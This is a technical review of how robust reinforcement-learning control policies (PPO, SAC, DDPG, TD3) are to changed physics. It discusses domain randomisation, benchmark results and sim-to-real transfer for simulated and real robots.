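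With fixed training physics, TRPO scored highest on the walker and half cheetah, and PPO scored highest on the other three tasks. DDPG scored lowest on four of the five. If the ± values are standard deviations over the 12 policies, PPO clearly outperformed DDPG on the hopper and both pendulums, but their scores on the walker and half cheetah are too close to rank.

The area increases with return at the nominal setting as well as with robustness, so a slow walker that copes with every change can score below a fast one that often falls. DDPG's low areas may therefore partly reflect policies that were weaker before the dynamics changed.

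Zhao and colleagues reported returns but not success rates. Only the pendulum's returns give a minimum failure rate, because each step with the pole up earns 1 and a drop lowers the return by at most 1,000. If the area is an average return, DDPG's 609 means that its policies dropped the pole in at least 39% of rollouts, and PPO's 942 means at least 6%. The true failure rates could be much higher if many poles fell late.

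For PPO on the walker, the paper also gives average returns at separate sizes of variation:

| Variation in the test | Trained with fixed physics | Trained with variation of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,725 | 3,418 |
| 0.2 | 3,229 | 2,985 |
| 0.4 | 2,462 | 2,468 |

The policies trained with fixed physics lost 13% of their return at the middle level and 34% at the highest. Randomised training brought no clear gain on this task. The randomised policies kept 72% of their nominal return at the highest level, compared with 66% for the fixed-physics policies, but only because their nominal return was lower.

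On the other four tasks, the area rose with randomised training, doubling on the half cheetah. By the same reading of the ± values, the gains on the half cheetah and double pendulum are clear, while those on the hopper and pendulum could be due to chance. The published table contains an error in the scores under noise in the physical parameters, where the half cheetah's entries for both kinds of altered training are identical to the hopper's. The dynamics scores have no such duplicates.

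### Does a high training return predict a fragile policy?

Zhao and colleagues compared seven variants of PPO that differed, for example, in network size and entropy bonus. For each task and type of test, they calculated the correlation between a variant's training return and its area under the curve. Of the 20 correlations, 18 were negative. They concluded that researchers who choose algorithms by training return will often pick the least robust one.

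For changed dynamics, the correlations were −0.42 on the walker, −0.42 on the hopper, −0.48 on the half cheetah, −0.63 on the pendulum and +0.32 on the double pendulum. None of these is significant at the 5% level, because with only seven points a correlation must exceed about 0.75 in magnitude. Three of the full set of 20 correlations are significant, those for the walker and half cheetah under observation noise and for the half cheetah under action noise. Eighteen of the 20 are negative, but this is weaker evidence than 18 independent results would be, because all four tests on a task use the same seven variants and training returns.

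How the variants trained may explain part of the pattern. PPO's training return on the walker was 3,129, but the trained policies averaged about 3,725 in tests with the same physics, perhaps because the tests switched off exploration noise. A variant with an entropy bonus acts more randomly during training, so its training return can be low even if the policy performs well without that randomness. Training on noisy observations has a similar effect. On the walker, the training return with noisy observations was 1,424, but the resulting policies averaged 3,683 in noise-free tests.

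A second observation avoids this problem because it follows a single algorithm. As PPO trained on the walker, its training return and its area under the curve first rose together, but the policy later overfitted to the training conditions. This is a good reason to test several checkpoints under changed physics, but it doesn't show that an algorithm with a higher training return is generally less robust.

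### Does SAC's entropy bonus make policies robust?

SAC has a reputation for robustness that DDPG and PPO lack. *RRLS* (Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for robust reinforcement learning, says earlier work showed SAC to be robust because of its entropy term. It cites Haarnoja and colleagues' paper with the four-legged robot, but that paper didn't test a gait trained without the entropy term.

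*Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (Eysenbach and Levine, 2021) illustrates the intuition with a simulated arm that learns to push a puck to a goal on an empty table and is then tested with an obstacle in the way. A policy trained for reward alone always takes the same route and almost always hits the obstacle, while one trained with an entropy bonus takes many routes, some of which still lead to the goal.

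An earlier proof in *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019) covered changes in the reward function but not in the dynamics. Eysenbach and Levine extended the argument to dynamics. Write $J(\pi;p,r)$ for the expected reward plus entropy bonus of policy $\pi$ under dynamics $p$. For rollouts of $T$ steps, they proved that

$$\min_{\tilde p\in\tilde{\mathcal P}}J(\pi;\tilde p,r)\ \ge\ \exp\big(J(\pi;p,\bar r)+\log T\big)$$

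$$\text{with}\quad \bar r=\tfrac1T\log r(s,a)+\mathcal H[s'\mid s,a]$$

The left side is the policy's score under the worst dynamics in a set $\tilde{\mathcal P}$ around the training dynamics. The right side is a lower bound on that score. Training can raise this bound by maximising the "pessimistic" reward $\bar r$. The logarithm makes bad outcomes count for more. A drop in reward from 1 to 0.01 is a loss of 0.99 on the original scale but 4.6 on the logarithmic one. The entropy term in $\bar r$ favours states from which the next state is hard to predict.

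This guarantee doesn't apply directly to an ordinary SAC policy, because SAC trains on $r$ rather than $\bar r$. Eysenbach and Levine state that the method is not robust with respect to the reward it trains on. An ordinary run does solve a robust problem, but for a different reward function.

The set $\tilde{\mathcal P}$ also depends on how random the policy is, and Eysenbach and Levine found robustness only with relatively large entropy bonuses. A common SAC setting adjusts the bonus to keep the entropy near −1 per action dimension. If actions run from −1 to 1, a Gaussian with that entropy has a standard deviation of about 0.09. The resulting small variation in commands from step to step differs from the effect of a worn motor, which weakens every command by the same proportion.

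The theorem also assumes random dynamics with finite entropy. In a deterministic simulator, each state and action leads to one next state, and a heavier body leads to a different one. The proof's measure of distance between dynamics becomes infinite when transitions seen in training are impossible under the new physics, so even a tiny change of mass falls outside the guaranteed set. Testers also usually run SAC with its mean action, which removes the variety of routes that helped in the puck example. The mean action may still be more robust because the policy trained with randomness in its own actions, but the theorem doesn't cover that case.

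The clearest evidence for an entropy bonus comes from PPO, because Zhao and colleagues trained it with and without one. They also tried a network with 16 units per layer instead of 64. The table gives the areas under the curve for changed dynamics.

| Task | PPO | PPO with entropy bonus | PPO with smaller network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 2,114 | 3,272 | 2,316 |
| Hopper | 1,640 | 1,780 | 1,970 |
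| Half cheetah | 1,871 | 2,677 | 3,035 |
| Pendulum | 942 | 1,000 | 999 |
| Double pendulum | 7,014 | 7,437 | 8,032 |

The entropy bonus raised PPO's score on every task, though only the walker's gain is large compared with the variation between policies. The smaller network also raised every score, by more than the bonus on three tasks. The bonus therefore seems to help PPO, but so does using a smaller network, which has nothing to do with random actions.

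Kuang, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Robust Policy against Disturbance in Transition Dynamics via State-Conservative Policy Optimization*, tested plain SAC with changed mass and friction. They trained five seeds per task, took four late checkpoints from each and ran every checkpoint eight times, which gave 160 rollouts per setting. Small changes cost little and large ones cost a lot. For a later experiment, they chose ranges wide enough for returns to fall markedly at the edges:

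| Task | Mass | Friction |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | ±60% | ±30% |
| Walker | ±30% | ±60% |
| Half cheetah | ±30% | ±90% |
| Double pendulum | ±60% | ±90% |

Even with SAC's entropy bonus, the walker lost much of its return when mass changed by about 30%, the largest change in the shifted test that Hamed and colleagues used. The same policy tolerated much larger changes in friction. The hopper showed the opposite pattern, so a single claim about how robust SAC is would be wrong for at least one of them.

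Kuang and colleagues also trained a version of SAC that lowers its value estimates where a small change of state would change them sharply. They left all other settings unchanged, including the entropy target, and the new version generally kept higher returns under changed mass and friction. SAC's entropy bonus had evidently left room for improvement, but both versions included it, so the comparison doesn't show how much the bonus contributed.

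Glossop (2022), in *Benchmarking Robustness of Reinforcement Learning Approaches using safe-control-gym*, compared SAC and PPO directly on a cart and pole, and PPO had the highest reward most often. Glossop tapped the pole, disturbed the cart's motor force and altered the sensor readings, but did not change the physical parameters. When a constant extra force acted on the cart, PPO maintained its reward until the force exceeded 5 newtons, far more than the other policies could tolerate. A constant force is closer to a lasting change in dynamics than step-by-step noise is, but unlike the effect of a weak motor, it doesn't grow with the command.

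Under some strong disturbances, SAC earned a higher reward than the other policies even though it was failing. Glossop traced this to the scoring, which divided each rollout's return by its length. SAC failed so quickly that its return was divided by only a few steps. SAC would have ranked below PPO in those tests if they had been scored by success rate.

None of these experiments trained SAC both with and without the entropy bonus and then tested the policies with a changed robot mass. The results are compatible with a modest benefit from entropy, but they give no reason to expect SAC to tolerate changed dynamics better than PPO.

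### What the robustness benchmarks add

Since 2021, several benchmarks have made perturbed tests easier to run. Their published results say less about the standard algorithms than their size suggests.

Yuan and colleagues changed the length of the pole and, separately, added noise to the force on the cart. They compared PPO with two controllers that start from a model of the physics. One was a linear quadratic regulator, a conventional method based on a linear approximation, and the other planned ahead using a model that it corrected from data. Both appeared less sensitive to pole length than PPO was, perhaps because even an inexact model still applies to similar systems. Neither handled noise better than PPO.

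The same test included a policy trained against adversaries that disturbed its commands. It handled noise well, as its training would suggest, but did less well when the pole's length changed, which is further evidence that noise tests can't replace tests with other masses or lengths. SAC appears elsewhere in the paper but not in this experiment.

Zouitine and colleagues used TD3, the successor to DDPG, as their standard algorithm. They trained ten seeds per task with fixed physics, then varied three parameters together over an evenly spaced grid and ran five rollouts per seed at each grid point. The table shows TD3's average return over the grid and its return at the worst point.

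| Task | Average over the grid | Worst point |
|---|---|---|
| Ant | 2,600 | −124 |
| Half cheetah | 2,351 | −546 |
| Hopper | 733 | 69 |
| Humanoid standing up | 100,533 | 64,577 |
| Walker | 2,965 | 114 |

Every robot except the humanoid had a near-zero or negative return at the worst point. The humanoid's return there was still 64% of its average, but without a success rate we can't tell whether it stood up.

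The grids are very wide, so these collapses are not surprising. The mass of one of the ant's legs goes up to 75 times its nominal value, and the walker's friction ranges from a seventh of nominal to almost six times nominal. The hopper's torso mass only goes up to 3.0, below the nominal 3.53 used in training, so the grid doesn't include the nominal robot or any heavier one. An engineer can therefore learn little from the result about a hopper with a payload.

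The main tables in Zouitine and colleagues' paper also rescale all scores so that TD3 gets 0 and a robust method called M2TD3 gets 1. This makes it easy to compare robust methods, but TD3 would get 0 whether it had lost 5% of its return or all of it. Judging how brittle a standard policy is requires the unscaled scores in the appendix, but these don't include a score at the nominal setting.

*Robust Gymnasium* (2025) covers more than 60 tasks and lets users disturb observations, actions, rewards and physics, but its experiments with PPO and SAC leave the physics unchanged. It tests both algorithms on the half cheetah under random noise, and PPO also on the ant under attacks on its observations and actions, some of them chosen by a large language model. On the half cheetah, both algorithms lost return under noise, and PPO lost more when it had been trained without the noise. The paper varies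 gravity, wind and body shape only for OMPO, an algorithm designed for changing dynamics, and does so during training as well as testing. These results therefore don't show how a PPO or SAC policy trained at one mass performs at another.

| Source | Standard algorithms | What changed in the test | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | TRPO, PPO, DDPG | Mass, friction, gravity, wind; noise | Return |
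| Yuan and colleagues | PPO | Pole length; noise in the force | Control performance |
| Kuang and colleagues | SAC | Mass, friction | Return |
| Glossop | PPO, SAC | Forces, actions, observations | Return divided by length |
| Zouitine and colleagues | TD3 | Mass, friction | Average and worst return |
| *Robust Gymnasium* | PPO, SAC | Noise in observations, actions, rewards; attacks on observations and actions | Return |

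None of the six reports a success rate for these tests. For PPO, Packer and colleagues' 2018 success rates fill part of the gap.

DDPG has the least evidence of the three algorithms. Only Zhao and colleagues tested it, with one implementation and one set of hyperparameters. TD3's results can't substitute for DDPG's, because TD3 changes how the critics learn and how often the actor updates, and either change could affect how the trained policy responds to a heavier robot.

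## What domain randomisation changes

The gentle pole-balancing policy from the previous section fails with the motor at 80% because its training never included a weak motor. Suppose the simulator redraws motor strength between 70% and 130% for every rollout. The gentle policy commands 1.2 times the acceleration needed to hold the pole, so it fails whenever the motor delivers less than 83% of its force, which happens in 22% of rollouts. The firm policy commands 1.46 times that acceleration and recovers at any strength above 68%. The gentle policy's failures can now lead training to favour the firm policy, even if it uses more effort.

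### The objective and the training loop

Ordinary training maximises the expected return at the nominal setting. Domain randomisation maximises the average return over simulators whose parameters $\theta$ come from a distribution $p_{\text{train}}$ that the engineer chooses. The training loop needs only one extra step:

1. Draw $\theta$ from $p_{\text{train}}$ and load it into the simulator.
2. Reset the robot and run the current policy, with its exploration noise, for one rollout.
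3. Add the transitions to the replay buffer (DDPG, SAC) or the current batch (PPO).
4. Update the networks by the algorithm's usual rule.
5. Return to the first step.

Some engineers do not redraw the parameters at every episode. For their bicycle robot, Jenelten and colleagues drew masses and friction coefficients once, at startup, but separately for each of 4,096 parallel simulators. Every batch of PPO data therefore still came from thousands of different simulated bicycles.

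Randomisation makes returns harder for the critic to predict. The same action in the same state may earn a high return on a light robot and a low one on a heavy robot, so a critic that doesn't receive the mass can only learn the average. Peng and colleagues therefore gave the simulator's parameters to the critic, which is used only during training, but not to the policy, which must run without them on a real robot.

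### Caution and sacrificed robots

A policy that can't distinguish between robots or floors must use the same behaviour for all of them. For example, a hypothetical walking robot might have three possible gaits and walk on three kinds of floor. A fall ends the rollout with a return of 100.

| Gait | Slippery floor | Normal floor | Grippy floor | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 500 | 500 | 500 | 500 |
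| Medium | 100 | 800 | 800 | 567 |
| Fast | 100 | 100 | 1,200 | 467 |

Training on the normal floor alone produces the medium gait. Training on all three floors equally often produces the same gait, because its gains on the other two floors outweigh its falls on the slippery one, giving it the highest average reward. The robot therefore falls on every slippery floor with or without randomisation.

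If slippery floors make up half of the training rollouts, the averages become 500, 450 and 375, and the slow gait has the highest. The robot no longer falls on any floor, but it earns 300 less than before on a normal one. The slow gait overtakes the medium gait when slippery floors reach 43% of training. The same objective can produce a cautious policy or one that fails in the hardest cases in exchange for more reward elsewhere, depending on how often the engineer includes those cases.

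A policy with memory could do better than either. If it detected the robot's feet slipping during the first few steps and chose the gait accordingly, its average over the three floors would be close to 833.

Jenelten and colleagues used randomisation partly to make their robot more cautious. Their indoor track had a ramp, a gap and a staircase. If the real robot accelerated too fast into the turn before the ramp, it slipped off the ramp. If it crossed the ramp too fast, it flew over the whole staircase and landed too hard. If it was too slow, its rear wheel hit the front edge of the stairs, which burst tyres and broke rims and even carbon frames. They spent several months adjusting the randomisation and the track to find a policy that was cautious enough to avoid these failures but fast enough to clear the gap.

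Vinitsky and colleagues found one case where randomised training made a policy worse across the same range it had trained on. They trained PPO with ten seeds on each of three simulated robots. Randomised training redrew friction and torso mass at every rollout, and the first test covered the same ranges. A second test gave different body parts the highest or lowest friction in the range. They also trained policies against five learned adversaries that disturbed the robot's commands. The table gives mean returns.

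| Robot and test | Fixed physics | Randomised physics | Five adversaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, training range | 1,182 | 2,662 | 2,021 |
| Hopper, mixed friction | 472 | 1,636 | 1,565 |
| Half cheetah, training range | 5,659 | 3,864 | 6,323 |
| Half cheetah, mixed friction | 5,592 | 3,656 | 6,406 |
| Ant, training range | 6,336 | 6,743 | 6,438 |
| Ant, mixed friction | 2,908 | 3,613 | 3,203 |

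Randomisation more than doubled the hopper's return and raised the ant's slightly, but it reduced the half cheetah's by a third. The half cheetah's friction varied between 0.1 and 0.9 times its nominal value, so the policies trained with fixed physics had not trained at any of these friction levels, yet they still outperformed the policies trained with randomisation.

The randomised half-cheetah policies did well at low friction and much worse elsewhere. Vinitsky and colleagues suspected that this was because the objective averages reward across simulators. Averaging can explain why a policy does badly in some simulators, but not why its average reward is lower than that of a policy trained without randomisation. PPO failed to find a policy that scored as well on the randomised objective as the fixed-physics one, so the training process must also be part of the cause, as they acknowledge.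 When they changed the friction range to between 0.5 and 1.5, randomised training produced the most robust policies of all the methods they compared.

To improve performance in the hardest cases, an engineer can maximise the conditional value at risk instead of the average. For the invented robot, an average over the worst third of floors would favour the slow gait. EPOpt takes this approach, but had mixed results in Packer and colleagues' benchmark. Changing the objective also can't help if the algorithm fails to find a good policy for it.

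### An early demonstration on a real arm

Peng and colleagues were among the first to show that a policy trained in simulation with randomised physics could transfer to a real robot. Their arm had to push a puck to within 7 centimetres of a target. They hardly calibrated the simulator, and the real and simulated joints moved quite differently when given the same commands. To compensate, they randomised the physics over very wide ranges, including a quarter to four times the nominal mass for each link and a fifth to 20 times the nominal damping for each joint.

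The reward was −1 at every step when the puck was away from its target and 0 otherwise, so early rollouts contained almost no useful signal. Training therefore replaced the original target in most stored rollouts with a place the puck had reached, which turned a miss into an example of success. Each policy trained on about 100 million steps, which took eight hours on 100 processor cores.

The comparison covers four policies, each tested in 100 simulated rollouts with randomised physics and in fewer rollouts on the real arm. The counts for the real arm below are calculated from the published rates.

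| Policy | Training physics | Randomised simulation | Real arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | Fixed | 51% | 0 of 10 |
| No memory | Randomised | 83% | 8 of 12 |
| Last eight states and actions as extra input | Randomised | 87% | 14 of 20 |
| Recurrent network, with learned memory | Randomised | 91% | 25 of 28 |

The two policies without memory differ only in the physics used to train them. If randomisation had made no difference on the real arm, a split at least as uneven as 0 of 10 against 8 of 12 would have a probability of about 0.2%. The benefit of memory is less certain, because the difference between 8 of 12 and 25 of 28 could easily be due to chance. These results are among the few relevant to DDPG, because the training method was a version of DDPG that supports memory and replaces targets.

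Peng and colleagues then retrained the recurrent policy, leaving out one source of variation each time. The real arm succeeded in 14 of 22 rollouts when the masses of its links were fixed during training, and in 13 of 27 when the puck's friction was fixed. The success rate fell further when training left out the random delay between actions (5 of 17) or the sensor noise (3 of 12).

### A test that every PPO policy passed

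Schwartz and colleagues trained 20 spacecraft policies, five for each combination of algorithm (PPO or SAC) and training (with or without randomisation). Randomised training varied thruster performance and external disturbances. All the policies trained for the same number of simulation steps and were tested on the same 401 rollouts, including 100 in each of the four perturbed conditions, which allows a direct comparison of PPO and SAC.

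The ten PPO policies succeeded in all 4,010 rollouts. Randomised training raised SAC's average success rate under the combined changes from 88.0% with nominal training to 96.6%. It also raised SAC's average in the other three perturbed conditions, including the one that changed only the starting states. Varied thrust and disturbances push the spacecraft into more positions and speeds during training, which may be why SAC succeeded more often from unfamiliar starts.

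Under combined changes, SAC failed in 60 of 500 rollouts without domain randomisation and 17 of 500 with it. Each set of 500 rollouts comes from only five policies, so one bad seed could account for most of the 60 failures. The improvement is therefore less clear than it would be if the rollouts were independent.

PPO's perfect scores can't show whether randomisation helped it, because they left no room for improvement. Even if randomisation had cut PPO's true failure rate from 1 in 500 rollouts to 1 in 5,000, there would be about a one-in-three chance that neither group failed in 500 rollouts each. A tester could learn more by making the changes larger until some PPO policies failed. A thruster that stays on would be a good fault to test, since it was the only one that made the conventional controller fail in the same simulator. Measures such as final position error or effort used can also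 distinguish between policies that all succeed.

PPO was more reliable than SAC on this task after the same number of training steps, even when only SAC was trained with randomisation. But SAC's returns rose more slowly during training, so it may have failed because it had not finished learning. Longer training could have made it as reliable as PPO without randomisation.

### Wider ranges and more algorithms

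Hamed and colleagues tested whether domain randomisation suits some algorithms better than others. Engineers often combine it with PPO, possibly because other algorithms cope badly with constantly changing physics. They trained PPO, SAC and TD-MPC2, the successor to the planning algorithm TD-MPC, on 18 simulated control tasks, at the nominal setting and with each of the four widths of randomisation. They then ran the policies through the near-nominal and shifted tests, each with 15 environments.

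PPO, SAC and TD-MPC2 could all benefit from randomisation, and none had a consistent advantage. For example, SAC improved substantially on two tasks with a two-legged walker. PPO's popularity may have more to do with speed. It ran in 2,048 simulators at once and often produced a good policy in less time than SAC and TD-MPC2, which each ran in a single simulator but generally needed fewer simulation steps. The comparison of times applies only to these commonly used setups.

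Training with wider randomisation ranges did not reliably improve transfer. In the near-nominal test, narrow randomisation often beat nominal training, but widening the ranges could undo the gain. In the shifted test, the broad and extensive ranges covered every tested value, but training on them didn't consistently beat training on the narrow or moderate ranges. On a task where a robotic finger spins an object, narrow randomisation worked well for all three algorithms even though the shifted environments lay outside its ranges.

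Hamed and colleagues suggest that wide ranges make the task harder to learn and spread the training data too thinly. The published ranges allow a rough calculation of how thinly. If the simulator draws the five factors independently and uniformly, these are the shares of training rollouts in which all five fall within the ranges of each test:

| Training | All five in near-nominal ranges | All five in shifted ranges |
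|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Every rollout | None |
| Moderate | 1 in 6.5 | 1 in 470 |
| Broad | 1 in 38 | 1 in 32 |
| Extensive | 1 in 610 | 1 in 520 |

Extensive training covers the full range of the shifted test, but it produces robots in that range no more often than moderate training does. Most of its rollouts have at least one factor more extreme than anything in either test. A network can also learn from similar robots, so these shares don't directly predict performance, but they do show that a training range can include a test without sampling it often.

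Hamed and colleagues tested only the best of six training runs, so their transfer results don't show whether randomisation makes training more or less reliable. Picking the best run can even favour unreliable training. Suppose two training ranges both produce policies with an average test return of 600, but the standard deviation between seeds is 50 for one and 200 for the other. If returns are normally distributed, the best of six runs would average about 663 for the first range and 853 for the second. The gap is smaller if the score used to pick the run only loosely predicts the test score.

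The results are also averages over ten episodes in each environment, so they compare how well the best available policies transfer on average but give little information about how often any of them fail.

In Zhao and colleagues' earlier experiments with PPO, the benefit also depended on the task. Randomised training doubled the half cheetah's score but brought no clear gain for the walker. Vinitsky and colleagues found the opposite result for the half cheetah, so whether randomisation helps doesn't depend on the robot alone. It also depends on the tested range and how the engineer chooses it.

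### When the mean and the spread both rise

In *GzDRL*, Haridevan, Kang and Shan (2026) tested randomisation on a simulated four-rotor drone that balances an inverted pendulum. They trained one version with fixed physics. For the other, they multiplied the mass, inertia and motor response times by separate factors between 0.9 and 1.1, and changed the factors every ten episodes. They then ran 1,000 episodes with randomised physics.

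| Training | Mean reward in the test | Standard deviation | Coefficient of variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed physics | 439.89 | 175.97 | 0.40 |
| Randomised physics | 642.97 | 232.07 | 0.36 |

Domain randomisation raised the standard deviation of returns by 32% and the mean by 46%, so the coefficient of variation fell slightly from 0.40. If every return had risen by 46%, the standard deviation would have reached 257 and the coefficient of variation would not have changed.

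Neither number gives the failure rate. In one special case the coefficient of variation would: if every failure returns 0 and every success returns the same amount, the success rate is

$$p=\frac{1}{1+\text{CV}^2}$$

This gives 86% for fixed training and 88% for randomised training, so randomisation would hardly have reduced failures and would mostly have made successful flights more rewarding.

A very different explanation fits the same figures. Suppose a complete flight returns 800. The policy trained with fixed physics might drop the pendulum in every episode, sometimes early and sometimes late. The randomised policy might complete 60% of its flights and average 407 in the failures, with a standard deviation of about 205. The success rate would then have risen from 0% to 60%, but Haridevan and colleagues don't report it, so readers can't tell which explanation is closer to the truth.

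Brittleness is a loss of success after a small change, so measuring it also requires a score at the nominal setting. The published training rewards, 428 for fixed physics and 398 for randomised physics, are a poor substitute. The randomised policy earned 245 more in the test than in training, although the physics varied in both, probably because the training figure includes early attempts or exploration noise. The fixed-physics policy may likewise have scored much higher at the nominal setting than in training, in which case it was brittle. If it also earned about 440 there, it was a weak policy rather than a brittle one.

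Haridevan and colleagues describe the randomised policy as more conservative because it earned less reward in training. One would also expect a lower reward if some of the randomised drones were harder to fly, so the lower reward alone isn't evidence of caution. They trained with PPO in their other experiments but don't name the algorithm for this one or give the number of training seeds. The result therefore isn't evidence about PPO in particular, and if they compared only one policy of each kind, another seed could have changed the gap between them.

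### A good simulated score and an immediate fall

Jenelten and colleagues give the starkest contrast between simulated and real tests. They trained two PPO policies for their bicycle robot on the same simulated trails, one with randomisation and sensor noise and one with neither. They tested both on trails of five difficulty levels, with all randomisation switched off and 4,000 simulated robots per level. The table gives the share of robots that survived.

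| Trail difficulty | Trained with randomisation | Trained without |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (easiest) | 94% | 95% |
| 1 | 93% | 97% |
| 2 | 92% | 97% |
| 3 | 86% | 94% |
| 4 (hardest) | 78% | 88% |

The paper describes the survival rates as comparable, but the policy trained without randomisation did better at every level. On the hardest trails it failed in 12% of rollouts, against 22% for the randomised policy. With 4,000 robots per level, chance differences between rollouts can't explain a gap of ten percentage points, though each policy was trained from a single seed. The randomised policy was also slightly faster on average, whereas randomisation is usually thought to make a policy slow and cautious.

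Policies trained without randomisation survived better in simulation than those trained with it, but on the real robot they shook violently and fell at once. Simulated survival was therefore a poor basis for choosing between them.

The simulated test gave that policy an advantage by exactly reproducing its training conditions. This nominal test couldn't show how either policy would cope with a change. The vibrations suggest that it missed a sensitivity to sensor noise. A policy trained only on perfect sensor readings can learn to react sharply to tiny differences, which on a real machine are often noise. This would fit Peng and colleagues' finding that leaving out sensor noise hurt performance on the real arm more than fixing the masses did. But the bicycle experiment removed noise, random pushes and varied physics together, so it can't show which of them the robot needed.

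Testing in a randomised simulator would have been a fairer comparison, but it can also overestimate how well a policy will work on a real robot. Peng and colleagues' policy trained with fixed physics succeeded in 51% of randomised simulations but in none of its ten attempts on the real arm. A rate of 51% could mean that the policy succeeds about half the time on every simulated arm, or that it nearly always succeeds on half of the arms and nearly always fails on the others. In the second case, the real arm may be like those on which the policy fails. Running the policy several times on each simulated arm would distinguish the two cases, and the tester could then check whether the real arm's measured properties resemble those of the arms on which the policy failed.

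Randomised training doesn't guarantee success on hardware either. Several of Xu and Tran's randomised cart-pole controllers passed their simulated tests and failed on the real machine. On the indoor track with the ramp and staircase, Jenelten and colleagues' randomised policy completed 99% of simulated runs and 8 of 10 real ones. Both falls came just after the landing on the stairs, where the robot can't correct a large sideways lean because its upper body has no joint for it. In simulation, the robot nearly always left the ramp in a good position to land, so the simulated runs rarely included the situation in which the real robot fell.
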